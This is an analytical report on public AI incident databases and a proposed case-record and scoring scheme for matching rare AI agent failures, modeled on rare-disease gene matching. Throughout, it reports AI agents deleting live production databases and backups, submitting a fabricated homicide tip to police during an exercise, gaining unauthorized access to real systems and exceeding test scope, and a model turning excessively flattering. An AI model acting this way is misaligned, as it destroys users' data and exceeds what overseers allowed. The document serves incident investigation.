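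The records are better for a deletion in April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* names the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the coding tool that ran it (Cursor) and the hosting service that held the data (Railway). It also notes that the agent was working on a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and used an access token with very broad permissions. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also names the model and Cursor, but describes the trigger only as the agent misinterpreting a routine task.

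| What an engineer would need | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | In neither record | Claude Opus 4.6, in both |
| Tools and permissions | Replit's platform | Cursor in both; Railway and the access token in the AIID |
| Trigger | In neither summary; the agent's own account in Fortune | A staging task in the AIID; "a routine task" in AIM |
| Logs | No field for them | No field for them |

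The details about PocketOS are in the prose, so an engineer can find them by reading but can't reliably filter for every deletion by one model version. The AIID has a field where editors enter the names of the products and models involved. Atherton and McGregor caution that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, and that researchers should not assume a system from 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

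An engineer who keeps looking will find more deletions. The AIID's editors link the Replit record to one from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files after misreading a sequence of commands. For the Replit record, the site also automatically suggests records about a security robot that drove into a fountain, a photo service that labeled Black people as gorillas, and a YouTube ban on a chess channel. In March 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code destroyed the developer Alexey Grigorev's live infrastructure and backups while moving a server.

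At least four coding agents destroyed people's data within ten months, and two of them ran on Anthropic's models. Both of those agents may have lost track of which system was live, or they may have had permission to delete things that no agent should be able to delete. An engineer can't tell which from the summaries. The summary of the Grigorev incident doesn't give the model version, and it attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, which would apply to most of the other incidents too.

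Adding more fields would not solve the problem by itself, because an editor working from a news article can't record what the journalist never learned. Kumar and colleagues designed the AIR specifically to capture how agents fail, and they mark a field as unknown when the sources don't contain the answer. The field for the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked or failed. The AIID also has optional fields for technical causes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries contain only the basic fields.

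The OECD's software writes each summary when an event enters the monitor, using at most three news articles. If the company publishes a technical explanation a month later, it will probably be too late to affect the summary.

AVID, one of the smallest databases, has the sort of record that a second organization could use. A 2025 report, which Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, describes a small language model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model gives different results for the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]" depending on the country. The report names the exact model, which anyone can download, and gives the exact input. Another organization could check for the same bias in a few minutes, so a few precise lines can be more useful than a long news story. Such a check is much harder for an agent failure that happens once in millions of uses and depends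 on what a tool returned a moment earlier.

### Seventy-seven entries and three cases

A database can contain too many records of one event and still miss nearly all others. Mengesha and colleagues found both problems when they looked into conversations between chatbots and people in the United States who were thinking about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot had encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

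Their search of the OECD's monitor returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, they found 12 matching records for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three reported on safety tests, and three described a wider problem. Together, the 12 records implied between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the records describing a wider problem.

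Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the true number from OpenAI's published figures about ChatGPT, assuming that people use other chatbots in much the same way and that those chatbots respond similarly. Their estimate was about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which people sought this kind of support roughly tripled, so the share that went badly fell. In the OECD's raw entries, the problem appeared to grow almost tenfold.

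Some of the overcounting occurs because the OECD's software attaches new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that an article published after that will probably become a separate event. Journalists often return to a story months or years later, when there is a lawsuit or an anniversary.

Mengesha and colleagues consider duplicates tolerable because so many harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum count for most of them. Duplicates would be a more serious problem for matching. Two records of one event share the product, the victim and the damage, so a matching system would probably rank them above any genuine match between separate events. Anyone looking for matches in AIM would have to remove the duplicates first, and Mengesha and colleagues needed human inspection to get from 77 entries to three cases.

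### What never reaches the news

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a failure must pass six filters before it can appear in a public database. Someone must notice the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it, 1 in 64 would end up in the database. Matching two cases requires both to be in the database, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 4,100 if the two were independent.

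Reports of similar failures are probably not quite independent. One widely reported failure makes journalists look for others, and people who had dismissed a similar experience may come forward. The article in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7311*, about the PocketOS deletion, also mentions earlier events of the same kind. But this helps only with failures dramatic enough to make the news.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to reach a database if it is dramatic, clearly the fault of AI, and harmful to an individual who speaks English and is willing to talk. But when a company catches a rare failure in its own systems, the damage may be slight, the staff may not know whether the model was at fault, and the company has little reason to tell a journalist. Atherton and McGregor also expect harms inside private organizations to be underrepresented, and they warn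 researchers not to treat a lack of records as a sign that nothing happened.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) would leave out many failures under its current rules, even if every company reported everything. An agent that ignored a stop command would qualify if it deleted a customer's records, or if the user cut its connection just before it could. If a built-in safeguard blocked the deletion, the event usually wouldn't qualify, because the rules require that something outside the system prevented the harm. If the agent only finished a report the user no longer wanted, the editors would probably treat it as an ordinary product error.

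The editors also normally exclude failures that stay inside testing. These rules are sensible for a record of harm, but an engineer looking for the cause might learn most from the blocked deletion, because a company with a working safeguard may also have kept good logs.

The AIR offers some indirect evidence that harm strongly affects which failures become public. Its records of generative AI agents that took some action include 38 failures with no attacker involved, and 34 of those harmed someone. The records also include 242 weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, only three of which had harmed anyone. Security researchers have long published weaknesses before criminals exploit them. There seems to be no comparable practice for agents that misbehave without being attacked, so the public mostly hears about these failures after they cause harm.

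Public databases do include some near misses. In an early classification of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 15 were near misses, 41 had caused harm, and the rest were unclear. Companies also disclose some failures voluntarily, as several AI developers did in the summer of 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* discusses three such disclosures and notes that the evidence is spread among parties with "divergent interests" in how others interpret it. A summary that relies on one party's statement may therefore omit facts that another party holds.

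Publicity also affects the numbers in other ways. The Agent Incident Registry states on its website that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." A single security research site is the main source for 75 of the 336 AIR records in which a generative AI agent acted. Excluding its records raises the share with actual harm from 24% to 31%.

Much of what the AI Incident Database (AIID) collects has little to do with malfunctions. In September 2026, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed five recent incidents. Two were about police officers who used license-plate readers to follow women, one was about a man accused of making sexual deepfakes, and one was about an attacker who had used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing. Only the fifth was the kind of failure that matters for matching. An AI note-taker had added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's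 medical record. One of the police cases dated from 2022, so it took almost four years to reach the database, and nobody could expect to find the logs of an AI failure after that long.

### What the databases are good for

The databases are an efficient way to find failures that have already happened in public. A company whose coding agent has just wiped a live database can discover within minutes that Lemkin, Grigorev and PocketOS had similar experiences. The records won't give the cause, but they make it less likely that the company's own setup is the whole explanation. Because the records include names, an engineer can also write to Lemkin or Grigorev and ask what happened just before the deletion, as two doctors would compare notes after a match.

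The AIID also keeps the full text of the articles behind each record and lets anyone download the whole database. Searching the articles may turn up details that didn't fit into the 500-character description. Such searches are harder with the OECD's monitor, which limits downloads to 100 results at a time.

Kumar and colleagues handle evidence carefully, and a matching network could copy their practices. Every AIR record has a permanent number and a word-for-word quotation from a source, and the curators set aside 52 leads because they could not retrieve any supporting evidence. Marking a field as unknown also prevents the common mistake of assuming that there were no safeguards because a record doesn't mention any.

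Developers can use public records to find failures that their tests don't cover. Kumar and colleagues compared the AIR with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. Each test hides an attacker's instruction in data that a tool returns to the agent. The AIR contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. A developer whose agent passed every InjecAgent test would still not know from those results how often it might delete a database unprompted.

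The databases are less useful for filtering out solved cases, as MyGene2 does, because few of their entries trace a failure to its source.

### Submitting a case in confidence

None of the six databases advertises a service for comparing organizations' private cases and putting the organizations in touch. Some protect the people who report. The AIID has accepted 934 anonymous submissions. AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, promises to handle reports "in strict confidence" but requires the sender's real name. Submissions to both databases are meant to become public entries, however, so anonymity doesn't help a company that wants to keep the failure itself private if the description reveals it.

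The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has the strictest source requirement. Anyone may submit a case and ask to be listed as "Anonymous", but its submission page says the curators must be able to retrieve a source and quote from it. A failure recorded only in a company's logs therefore doesn't qualify unless the company first publishes something about it. The AIID's variants are an exception to the general reliance on published sources, but each variant must be attached to an earlier public incident, so two companies that have each seen a new failure once could not use variants to find each other.

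The OECD has been developing an open submission process, with a common reporting format, to supplement the news. This could bring in cases that no journalist covered. Its published plans would add these reports to the public monitor, alongside court rulings and regulators' decisions, but do not include a private channel for comparing the reports.

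## Writing a case record that another organization can match

To compare failures that never became public, organizations would have to describe them in a form that others can search. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that fills in web forms by asking it to complete a pothole report on a city's website. The agent invents an address and sends the report. Nine days later a city inspector writes back that there is no pothole there, and an engineer at the company wonders whether anyone else's agent has done something like this.

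The engineer needs to write a *case record*, a structured description of one failure that others can compare with their own. A doctor's query to Matchmaker Exchange lists the patient's features separately from the candidate gene. An AI case record needs to separate what the agent did, which the logs show, from what may have caused it, which is usually a guess.

### What the agent did

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide through an online form used by the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general.

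The headline *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) makes this sound like a lie. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, but says its view may change. If one engineer files such a case under deception and another files a similar one under misunderstood exercises, a search will not connect them. The behavior field should say that the agent sent a real form during an exercise, since both engineers would probably agree on that. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog favor similarly concrete descriptions, such as altering records or hiding a code change, because other people can then measure the same failures.

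The record should also state whether the failure happened in a test or in real use, whether the agent could reach live systems, what its instructions covered, and how much it could do without approval. Kumar and colleagues rate an agent's autonomy on four levels, from assistant to fully autonomous, based on what it did during the event rather than how the product was marketed. They class the Replit agent that deleted a live database as semi-autonomous because it ran the commands without approval for each one but was working on a task its user had given it.

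The result of an action often depends on luck. The police department's system flagged the homicide tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. An engineer can therefore use result and severity to decide which matches to investigate first, but not to judge whether two failures are similar.

If the engineer knows how often the behavior occurred, that is worth adding, along with the total number of runs, because a count is of little use without the total. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Another evaluator with a similar setup could expect to see that behavior within a day of testing, and would learn something if it didn't.

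### What could take the place of the candidate gene

Matching records by model version can miss cases that belong together, although the version is easy to record and Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* lists the others as Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model. A search by version, starting from any of the four, would have found none of the others. The incidents had the test environment in common, since the same outside partner had built all four evaluations and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

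Searching only by environment would have missed a different case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. That incident involved the same model as one of the four but shared no misconfiguration with any of them. A record therefore needs several fields for suspected causes, and a match on any one should be enough to bring up the case.

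The training environment, meaning the tasks and feedback that shaped the model, could explain why several versions misbehave in the same way. Only the developer can fill in this field, and it may not know the answer. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. Ezell and colleagues cite this as an example of how little anyone understands such causes.

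A deployer can more easily investigate the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok made the chatbot bring up the same political topic in unrelated conversations. If the behavior disappears when the deployer restores the old prompt, the changed prompt is a likely cause. But most deployers write their own system prompts, so two records will rarely contain the same text. A short description of the prompt, such as "bars payments, does not mention forms", is more likely to match.

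Tools and agent software are closer to genes in that all their users share the same names and version numbers for them. The same browser tool may run with models from three developers. If a bug in the tool makes a live page look like a copy, organizations could use the tool's name to connect failures that nobody would otherwise compare.

The most informative field is the trigger, the event in the agent's input that set off the behavior. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that normally looks up a user's orders but gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests blocks the lookup. Anyone who recorded only the bad advice would probably blame the model. Ezell and colleagues also cite two accidents involving the same kind of autonomous vehicle. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, yet a database could give both the same labels for harm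 and technical cause. A trigger field would distinguish them. The trigger can be hard to identify, though, because a long agent transcript contains thousands of details, and an engineer with a single case has to guess which one mattered.

### Why there is no gene list for AI failures

Geneticists can search by gene because almost everyone has the same set of roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and an international committee gives each one an official name. AI models have no such list. A model's parameters are billions of numbers without individual names or known functions, and a parameter in one model usually has no counterpart in a model another company trained. The cause of a failure may also be outside the model, in a prompt or a tool, and people write new prompts and tools every day.

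Coincidental matches are therefore much more common with model versions than with genes. Two genes picked at random from 20,000 are the same one time in 20,000. If ten model versions were equally popular, two unrelated failures would involve the same version one time in ten.

Engineers also have less data to go back to than geneticists do. When a laboratory sequences a patient's genes, it reads even the genes nobody suspects, so it can check them again if one is later linked to a disease. An engineer can re-examine only what the software logged. If it didn't log the browser tool's version, nobody can search for that version six months later.

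A shared list of genes also helps to translate between vocabularies. *Phenotype-driven strategies for exome prioritization of human Mendelian disease genes* (Smedley and Robinson, 2015) describes a program, Phevor, that relates human symptoms to traits in mice by finding terms attached to the same gene. Anyone connecting two AI taxonomies, however, has to write the rules by hand. Kumar and colleagues wrote such rules to connect their Agent Incident Registry to a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a security organization. They assigned an average of 2.14 codes per record, and 36 of their 487 records fell outside the OWASP list's scope.

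### A vocabulary for behavior

An AI network would have a weaker clue to the cause, so it would depend more on how well its members describe behavior. Doctors have the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which Robinson's group in Berlin first released in 2008. The group drew the early terms from descriptions in OMIM, a catalog of genetic diseases. The HPO now has about 18,000 terms, each with a permanent number and usually a definition and synonyms. Every term below the root links to at least one broader term, and some link to two. For example, a hole between the heart's upper chambers is listed under abnormalities of those chambers and under abnormalities of the wall that divides them.

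Curators maintain the HPO publicly on GitHub, where doctors and researchers can request new terms or point out errors. They publish new versions several times a year. When they retire a term, they do not reuse its number, so old records stay readable. An AI vocabulary would need this rule even more, because agents gain new abilities and new ways to fail much faster than people develop new symptoms.

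Smedley and Robinson name six vocabularies besides the HPO for describing patients, including the International Classification of Diseases, but the matching programs they reviewed all used the HPO. They tested how well those programs worked with poor descriptions. They described each simulated patient first with all the recorded features of a disease, then with only three chosen at random, and finally with those three after making two vaguer and adding two unrelated terms. A network for matching AI failures could degrade its own records in the same way to find out how much detail matching requires.

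Existing AI taxonomies would describe the pothole report roughly as follows.

| Vocabulary | Likely label for the pothole report |
|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Browser agent; agent acted; autonomous action with no adversary |
| OWASP's ten risks for agents | Tool misuse |
| Ezell and colleagues' causal factors | Lack of task clarity; misinterpretation of the user's intentions |
| Anthropic's categories of October 2026 | Submitting a sensitive form on a real website, if a pothole report counts as sensitive |

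The Agent Incident Registry sorts triggers into eight families. Most concern attacks, security weaknesses, misuse or the physical environment. Only one covers agents that act on their own without an attacker, so an agent that wiped a database and one that reported a pothole could both belong to it.

Ezell and colleagues go into much more detail, listing 46 possible factors in nested levels like the HPO's. But the list consists mainly of explanations. An engineer usually can't choose between "lack of task clarity" and "misinterpretation of intentions" until somebody has investigated, and both may be true of the pothole report. The list is therefore a good source of terms for the suspected-cause fields but not for the behavior field.

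Anthropic's wording is the most useful for a search. It comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the company's recent cases into only four categories. A shared vocabulary could collect phrases like these and arrange them from general to specific, for example:

- Took a real action during an exercise
  - Contacted an outside party
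    - Submitted a web form
    - Sent an email

An engineer whose agent emailed a real customer during a drill could then find the pothole report through the term both reports share, "contacted an outside party". Without the broader terms, a precise description can exclude the cases it was meant to find. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when designing searches of incident databases. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would fully match few records but partly match many others about adults or about attempts. They treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that a question may be too specific.

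### Would two engineers choose the same terms?

A vocabulary works only if people in different organizations apply it in the same way. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 of their records, but that person could see the labels already assigned. A reviewer who sees an answer is more likely to accept it, so they report no figure for agreement. They marked 113 records, almost a quarter, as debatable on the basic question of who or what had acted. The share of agent actions that caused real harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how one settles those cases.

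Raw agreement can also be misleading. In the registry, the label "agent acted" applies to 78% of records. Two people who assigned labels at random, in the registry's proportions, would agree about 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two engineers agreed on 80% of the records, kappa would be only about 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

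Small disagreements add up across a record's fields. If two engineers choose the same term 80% of the time in each of five fields, and their choices are independent, they will agree on all five only 33% of the time. Before a network opened, several companies could separately describe the same 50 transcripts and compare their records. The vocabulary's editors would then need to merge the terms that people kept confusing or define them better.

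### The pothole report, written out

The details below are invented. The middle column is the minimal record, which another organization would search. The full record adds the details in the last column, which the company would keep for an investigation.

| Field | Minimal record: needed for matching | Full record: only for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Number and contact | R-0092; an email address | Engineer who holds the files |
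| Behavior | Submitted a real web form during an exercise | Invented an address; reported the exercise as complete; did not log in or try to hide the action |
| Setting | Internal test on a live website; no approval for each step; instructions did not mention sending forms | Full system prompt and wording of the task |
| Result and severity | Reached an outside party; slight (for sorting matches only) | Inspector visited the address; company apologized |
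| Model | Family M, version 4.2 | Exact snapshot, randomness settings |
| Tools and agent software | Browser tool B, version 3.1 | Permissions, configuration, recent changes |
| Suspected trigger | "Save draft" button failed one step earlier; unconfirmed | Copy of the page and the error message |
| Date | May 2026 | Sent May 3, noticed May 12 |
| Frequency | – | Once in 2,300 runs |
| Training | – | Developer's list of changes since version 4.1 |
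| Transcript | – | All inputs, outputs, tool results and written reasoning |

Some fields in the middle column should be optional. Like Matchmaker Exchange, an AI network could require very little: a number, a contact and a behavior. Engineers are more likely to file a record if it takes ten minutes. The other fields help rule out chance resemblances.

Ezell and colleagues divide the information in much the same way. They propose that incident reports include the model version, basic facts about tools, and redacted logs, and that companies keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. They warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. If an agent wrote "this is only a test site," the engineer can treat the statement as a clue but shouldn't record it as the cause.

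The homicide tip would be a plausible match for this record. In both cases an agent sent a real form during an exercise, and its instructions left a gap in the same place, though the models are different. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't identify the browser software or mention anything that failed just before the tip, so there is nothing to compare with the broken button, the most promising clue in the pothole record. If Anthropic had filed a record with a contact address, the engineer could ask Anthropic whether its model had tried to do something else first.

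### When the model has been replaced

Anthropic discovered the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 in August 2026, seven months after it happened. By then the company had reported incidents involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A second case of a rare failure may easily involve a model version that didn't exist when the first occurred.

A record should identify the model at several levels, from the family down to the exact snapshot, so that a search can widen from one version to related ones. Customers often request a model by a general name that the developer later points to a newer version, so the engineer should save the version that answered, if the service reports it. Family names are only a rough guide to which models are related, because two products with different names may share a base model or much of their training. A developer could give related models a common code without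 revealing what they share, although some would probably consider even that a trade secret.

Engineers can also rerun a case on each new version and add the result to the record, but a clean result is weak evidence that a rare failure has been fixed. If the agent sends a real form once in 2,300 runs, 200 reruns have only an 8% chance of repeating the failure even if nothing has changed. The odds may be much better if the engineer can rebuild the exact page and the failed button, so both are worth saving. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to give investigators secure access to the model version involved, with the same surrounding software. For a withdrawn model, this is possible only if the developer has kept it.

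### Saving the evidence before the logs expire

The homicide tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Under 30-day retention, its transcript would have been deleted six weeks before anyone noticed the tip. Even if a company notices a failure at once, it may delete the log before a second case appears. If the second case is equally likely to appear on any day of the following year, there is about an 8% chance that it will appear within the 30 days that the first case's log is kept.

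Filing a record should therefore automatically stop the deletion of the logs behind it. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when a case needs investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases from a user's account. Some evidence isn't in the logs. The city may redesign its form, so the engineer needs a copy of the page as it was on May 3. The user's permissions and browser settings may exist only on the user's computer.

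None of this helps with failures that nobody has noticed. For those, a company could delete the text of each run on schedule but keep a short summary listing the model and tool versions, the sequence of actions, and any error codes. In the pothole case, the summary would show a failed "save draft" followed by a submission, and an engineer could search for that pattern a year later. The summary would omit the task's wording, so the engineer couldn't tell whether a submission was part of an exercise unless the software had also marked the run as a test. If a developer has promised to keep no data, the deployer would have to produce the summaries itself.

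## Scoring whether two records may describe the same failure

A network with 10,000 records contains about 50 million pairs, too many to compare by hand, so software has to pick out the few that an engineer should check. Each pair it flags is a *candidate match*, meaning that the two records may describe the same failure.

The software can look for an identical entry in both records, such as the same gene or the same version of a browser tool. It can also measure how close the records' terms are in a shared vocabulary, or use a language model to compare what people wrote in their own words. Medical databases mostly combine matching on identical genes with comparing terms in a shared vocabulary. For AI failures, the best evidence so far comes from comparing text.

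### Looking for an identical entry

By default, GeneMatcher compares only gene identifiers, according to Matchmaker Exchange. Two submissions match if they list the same gene, and the match gets no score. MyGene2 does the same. GeneMatcher's users can add a disease number, a position in the genome or clinical features to a search, and decide whether a match must include them. The two seqr databases also require a shared gene, but then rank the results by clinical features, the variant's type and position, and whether the variant is in one or both copies of the gene.

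This approach assumes that both laboratories have flagged the right gene and that few unrelated patients will share it. If so, a doctor gets a short list to check. But laboratories flag some genes in many patients. Wohler, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *PhenoDB, GeneMatcher and VariantMatcher, tools for analysis and sharing of sequence data*, followed up 413 of their project's candidate genes. Unrelated researchers had entered 163 of these between 5 and 151 times, for patients whose features varied widely.

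An AI network could use a tool's version in the same way. The pothole report, in which an agent sent a real web form during an exercise, would match any other record that lists "Browser tool B, version 3.1". It would not match a record where that field is blank, or one that lists version 3.2, even if both versions have the same bug.

The model version alone would be a poor way to match records. With ten equally popular versions, the pothole report would share its version with about 1,000 of 10,000 records. Suppose that 1 record in 50 lists the same browser tool and 1 in 1,000 the same trigger. Requiring the same model and tool leaves about 20 coincidental matches, and requiring the same trigger as well leaves an average of 0.02. These figures assume that the fields are independent, which they often won't be. If nearly everyone who uses browser tool B runs it with the same model, then requiring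 the same model as well as the same tool rules out few coincidental matches.

### Giving rare behaviors more weight

A program that compares behavior could simply count the terms that two records share. But "gave false information" might apply to half of all AI failures, so sharing it means very little. Researchers measure how informative a term is by its *information content*, or IC:

IC(term) = −log(share of records that have the term)

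With base-10 logarithms, a term found in half of all records has an IC of 0.3, and a term found in 1 record in 1,000 has an IC of 3. SimPheny, a program that compares undiagnosed patients with diagnosed ones, uses the same definition (Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations*).

PatientMatcher and PhenomeCentral turn information content into a similarity score called simGIC. *Similarity-based search of model organism, disease and drug effect phenotypes* describes it as a weighted form of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items in either. simGIC adds up information content instead of counting items:

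simGIC = (total IC of the terms in both records) / (total IC of the terms in either record)

Suppose an engineer compares the pothole report with two other records. In one, an agent emailed a real customer during a drill. In the other, a customer service chatbot made up a rule and promised someone a refund. The frequencies below are invented for a hypothetical network of 10,000 records. A record that has a specific term also has the broader terms above it in the vocabulary.

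| Term | Records with the term | IC | Pothole report | Email in a drill | Refund promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave false information | 5,000 | 0.3 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Invented a detail | 2,000 | 0.7 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Took a real action during an exercise | 100 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Contacted an outside party | 20 | 2.7 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Submitted a web form | 10 | 3.0 | Yes | – | – |
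| Sent an email | 10 | 3.0 | – | Yes | – |
| Promised a refund | 10 | 3.0 | – | – | Yes |

The pothole report shares two terms with each of the other records, out of six that appear in either record of the pair, so the plain Jaccard index is 0.33 for both pairs. But the terms shared with the email record have a total IC of 4.7, while those shared with the refund record total only 1.0. The IC of all six terms adds up to 11.7 in both comparisons, so simGIC is 0.40 for the email record and 0.09 for the refund record. The engineer would look at the email record first, which seems right.

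The formula can give a more thorough record a lower score. If the engineer who filed the email record had noted two more details, each with an IC of 2.5, the record's score would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.28, even though nothing in it contradicts the pothole report. A network would need to adjust somehow for records of very different lengths.

Terms that software fills in automatically can also make unrelated records look similar. Cooperstein and colleagues removed all terms about pregnancy and birth from their patients' records because early data-entry forms had often filled them in whether or not they were relevant. If an AI company's reporting tool ticked "internal test" by default, all its records would look slightly more alike.

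If every record is counted separately, one company filing 500 records about a single bug can make a rare behavior look common, and the behavior then loses most of its weight. SimPheny avoids this by taking each term's frequency from a catalog of diseases, in which every disease counts once no matter how many patients have it. An AI network could similarly count each group of duplicate or already linked records once.

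Calculating a tool or model's IC from its share of failure records can be seriously misleading. Suppose 1% of all agents use browser tool B, but a bug in it causes 20% of the failures in the network. The tool would have an IC of 0.7 based on its share of records, but 2.0 based on its share of use. The worse the bug, the less weight the first method would give to the tool that contains it. To calculate IC from use instead, developers and tool makers would have to share at least rough figures on how widely each tool and model is used.

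### Combining a key with a similarity score

PatientMatcher gives up to 0.75 points for genetic similarity and up to 0.25 for similar features. Two patients get the full 0.75 only if they share the exact variant as well as the gene. RD-Connect gives 0.5 for any shared candidate gene and up to 0.5 for features. PhenomeCentral averages a gene score and a feature score. The gene score is 1 if the patients share a candidate gene, and the feature score is based on simGIC. Patients with the same diagnosis get a bonus.

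The table below omits the bonus and uses "similar features" to mean a feature score of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Two patients with | GeneMatcher (default) | PatientMatcher | RD-Connect | PhenomeCentral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same variant, similar features | Match | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The same variant, no features in common | Match | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different genes, identical features | No match | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
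| Different genes, similar features | No match | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

PatientMatcher always gives a shared variant more weight than shared features, so a patient who shares only the variant ranks above one who has identical features but not the variant. This suits a disease like the one caused by EXTL3, whose patients looked very different from one another. RD-Connect and PhenomeCentral score a perfect match on features the same as a match on the gene, which helps if a laboratory has flagged the wrong gene. DECIPHER compares features only if it has no genetic data to compare.

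An AI network that copied PatientMatcher's weights and used the model version in place of the gene would rank about 1,000 records that share the pothole report's model above all others. The homicide tip, in which another company's agent also sent a real form during an exercise, would rank below them. Equal weights would help, but they would still score a shared popular model the same as a shared obscure tool.

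A better method would treat suspected causes like any other term and weight them by rarity. The pothole report's model version would have an IC of 1.0, its browser tool 1.7 and its trigger 3.0. A shared trigger would then count three times as much as a shared model version, and nobody would need to decide in advance which field is the AI equivalent of a gene.

Each medical node also uses its own scale. A score of 0.5 from RD-Connect may mean a shared gene and nothing else, while PatientMatcher cannot give 0.5 without some genetic similarity. Someone who queries both can't merge the two lists by score. One solution is to report how often chance alone would produce a score that high. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases* describes Phenomizer, a program that calculates this when it compares a patient to known diseases, and ranks the diseases by the result.

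### Comparing what people wrote

Engineers may describe a failure in a paragraph and never choose terms from a vocabulary. A language model can compare such descriptions by turning each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. For two lists a and b, it is

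cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, using an October 2024 copy of the AI Incident Database. It contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports that users had submitted and editors had approved. For each of 475 test reports, a program ranked the incidents by similarity, and the researchers checked how high it placed the incident editors had attached the report to.

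They compared seven methods. The simplest was BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The others were BM25 with extra search phrases written by a language model, three embedding models, and two *cross-encoders*, which read both texts together and give a single score. They trained the embedding models and cross-encoders on three-quarters of the data.

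| Method | Correct incident in the top 3 | Correct incident in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| BM25 with extra phrases | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Better of the two cross-encoders | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Best embedding model | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The best embedding model was small enough to run on a workstation with a consumer graphics card. Its top-three accuracy fell to 77.2% when it was given only the titles. But it was slightly more accurate on reports shorter than the median (98.9%) than on longer ones (97.3%), so a short, well-written record may be enough.

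These are excellent results for finding several accounts of one event. A matching network could use the method right away to remove duplicates.

The same details could mislead a program that links separate events. Russo and colleagues illustrate their task with two articles about a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. Both mention Amazon, New Jersey and the 54 workers who needed treatment. A report of an unrelated accident at that warehouse would share more of these details than a report of another company's robot with the same software bug.

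The test was easier than real matching in other ways. Every test report belonged to one of the 815 incidents, so the program was never tested on a report with no match. Rare failures will usually have no match, but a ranked list always puts some incident first. Each incident also had almost five reports on average, and Russo and colleagues don't mention keeping reports of the same incident together when they divided the data. The models had therefore probably trained on other articles about many of the test incidents.

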